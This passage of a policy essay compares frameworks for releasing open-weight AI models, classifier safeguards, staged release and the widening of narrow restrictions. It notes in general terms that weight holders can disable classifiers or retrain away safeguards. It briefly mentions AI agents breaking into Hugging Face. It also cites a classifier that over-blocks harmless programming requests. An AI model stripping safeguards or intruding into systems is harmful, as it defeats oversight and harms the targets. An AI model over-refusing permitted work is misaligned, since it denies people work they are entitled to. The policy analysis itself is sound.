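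The chokepoint works only while the developer controls the model. Anyone with the weights can switch off a classifier, although the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a classifier can still prevent accidents and deter unskilled users. Some hosted models are vulnerable too, because developers let customers retrain them, and retraining can override the safeguards.

This kind of restriction is easy to end because a developer can relax a classifier at any time. It would make sense to reconsider it once attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards, since it would then mainly burden honest users of the hosted version. Until then, its benefit is hard to measure because the laboratory trial described earlier tested only mid-2025 models.

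### Case-by-case limits on open-weight releases

Developers can also decide model by model whether to publish the weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to guide this decision. It covers only models near the frontier in a dangerous field, so most open models would not need the extra checks.

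The guide weighs three sources of risk against a society's resilience:

- **Deployment environment** means where and under what oversight people will run the model. A published model may run anywhere, with nobody monitoring it.
- **Threat source** means who or what could cause harm. Attackers range from ordinary users to well-funded organizations with their own data and computing power.
- **Enabling capability** means what the model could do without its safeguards. Testers have to retrain it as an attacker would.

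The release becomes unacceptable when these three together exceed what society can absorb. Skilled attackers also make unskilled ones more dangerous, since one skilled group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

Suppose a new open model could help a gang break into hospitals and lock their records. Publishing it might cause weeks of disruption across a country if most hospitals keep no offline backups, but might be acceptable once they can restore their records within a day. A restriction on publishing the model can therefore be lifted as defenses improve, which makes it a good fit for a resilience-first strategy, at least in principle.

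Nobody can yet calculate when that point arrives. The guide gives no formula and recommends a "holistic judgment". Researchers have no agreed way to measure resilience either, as Gandhi and colleagues found when they assessed Australia. Released weights reach every country at once, but resilience varies between countries. A release that American hospitals could withstand might do serious damage in a country with fewer security staff. If the risk is an outbreak that could cross borders, the release decision may need to depend most on the least prepared country.

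The guide sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models with ordinary precautions. They should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, for example by hosting a model while they evaluate it, and suspend the release of red-zone models. If reviewers move a model into the red zone after it has been published, the only remaining options are measures elsewhere, such as limits on hosting platforms.

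Z.AI's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is an example of staged release. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access through hosted services, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that an open-weight developer can delay publication voluntarily, but not that the delay was long enough. Z.AI also helped write the guide that presents this release as an example to follow.

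*Beyond the Binary*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote in July 2025 and posted more widely in February 2026, starts with a stricter requirement. Developers would have to provide credible evidence that they can control a model's risks before they publish it.

| | *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | *Beyond the Binary* |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the risk exceed what society can absorb? | Has the developer shown that release is safe enough? |
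| Who sets the limits | Mainly developers, with outside audits of the most capable models | AI safety institutes and specialists in each hazard |
| Place of resilience | Part of the release decision | A separate investment that should accompany it |
| Options between open and closed | Staged release, hosted access, downloads for approved users | Downloads for verified researchers, sandboxes without access to the weights |

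*Beyond the Binary* makes a good case for common standards. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible risk from its Claude Opus 4 involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on some general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution may achieve little if another applies a different standard, though it does not prove that R1 was more dangerous, because those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk.

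Letting verified researchers download the weights preserves much of the scientific value of openness, but each copy could leak. If each institution had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 institutions and 92% with 500. A sandbox, in which researchers work with the model on someone else's servers, avoids most of this risk but is less useful for research that requires examining or changing the weights directly.

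Neither approach helps much against a developer that refuses to cooperate. The guide also leaves out loss of control because it found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. Even Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious on this point. A green rating therefore offers little reassurance to someone whose main fear is an AI takeover.

### Do narrow limits stay narrow?

Opponents of restrictions fear that a narrow rule will become a broad one, and US biology policy offers some evidence for this. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes proposals to lower the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50, and the November policy uses the lower figure. According to guidance from Rutgers University, the previous federal framework defined dangerous sequences as those that match regulated agents, but from 13 October 2026 it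 was due to include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even in unregulated organisms.

Rules for research have moved in the same direction. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that in July the White House replaced oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research might lead to.

Each change had a plausible reason. Lowering the minimum length makes it harder to evade screening by splitting up an order, and a list of known pathogens cannot catch a new one. But broader definitions are harder to follow. Less than two weeks before the October deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance. Without that guidance, suppliers have to guess, and may refuse harmless orders to be safe. The November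 policy then replaced the framework.

AI safeguards can widen in the same way, as Fable 5's did when its new classifier blocked harmless programming requests more often. A good rule would require officials or developers to show that each extension passes the five tests on its own. Otherwise they could use the argument for blocking a smallpox sequence to justify checks on much less dangerous work.

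The opposite objection is that narrow limits miss dangers nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which an AI system can become more capable after its developer has finished testing the model:

- **More computing time.** One technique let a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models by generating and combining many attempts.
- **Better surrounding software.** Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
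- **Restricted data or equipment.** Specialized data can sometimes improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation.

Any of these could push a model that was in the green zone at release beyond what society can absorb. The third is a particular problem for data filtering, because a government or a well-connected attacker may have the data the developer left out.

Officials would do better to review the list of hazards often, let new entries expire unless evidence supports them, and rely on general defenses for unlisted dangers. Restricting more things in advance is how narrow limits widen. None of the four restrictions would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July. The agents were not ordering DNA, and their developer was running them on purpose. An automated alarm detected the intrusion without anyone having to predict who or what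 the intruder would be.
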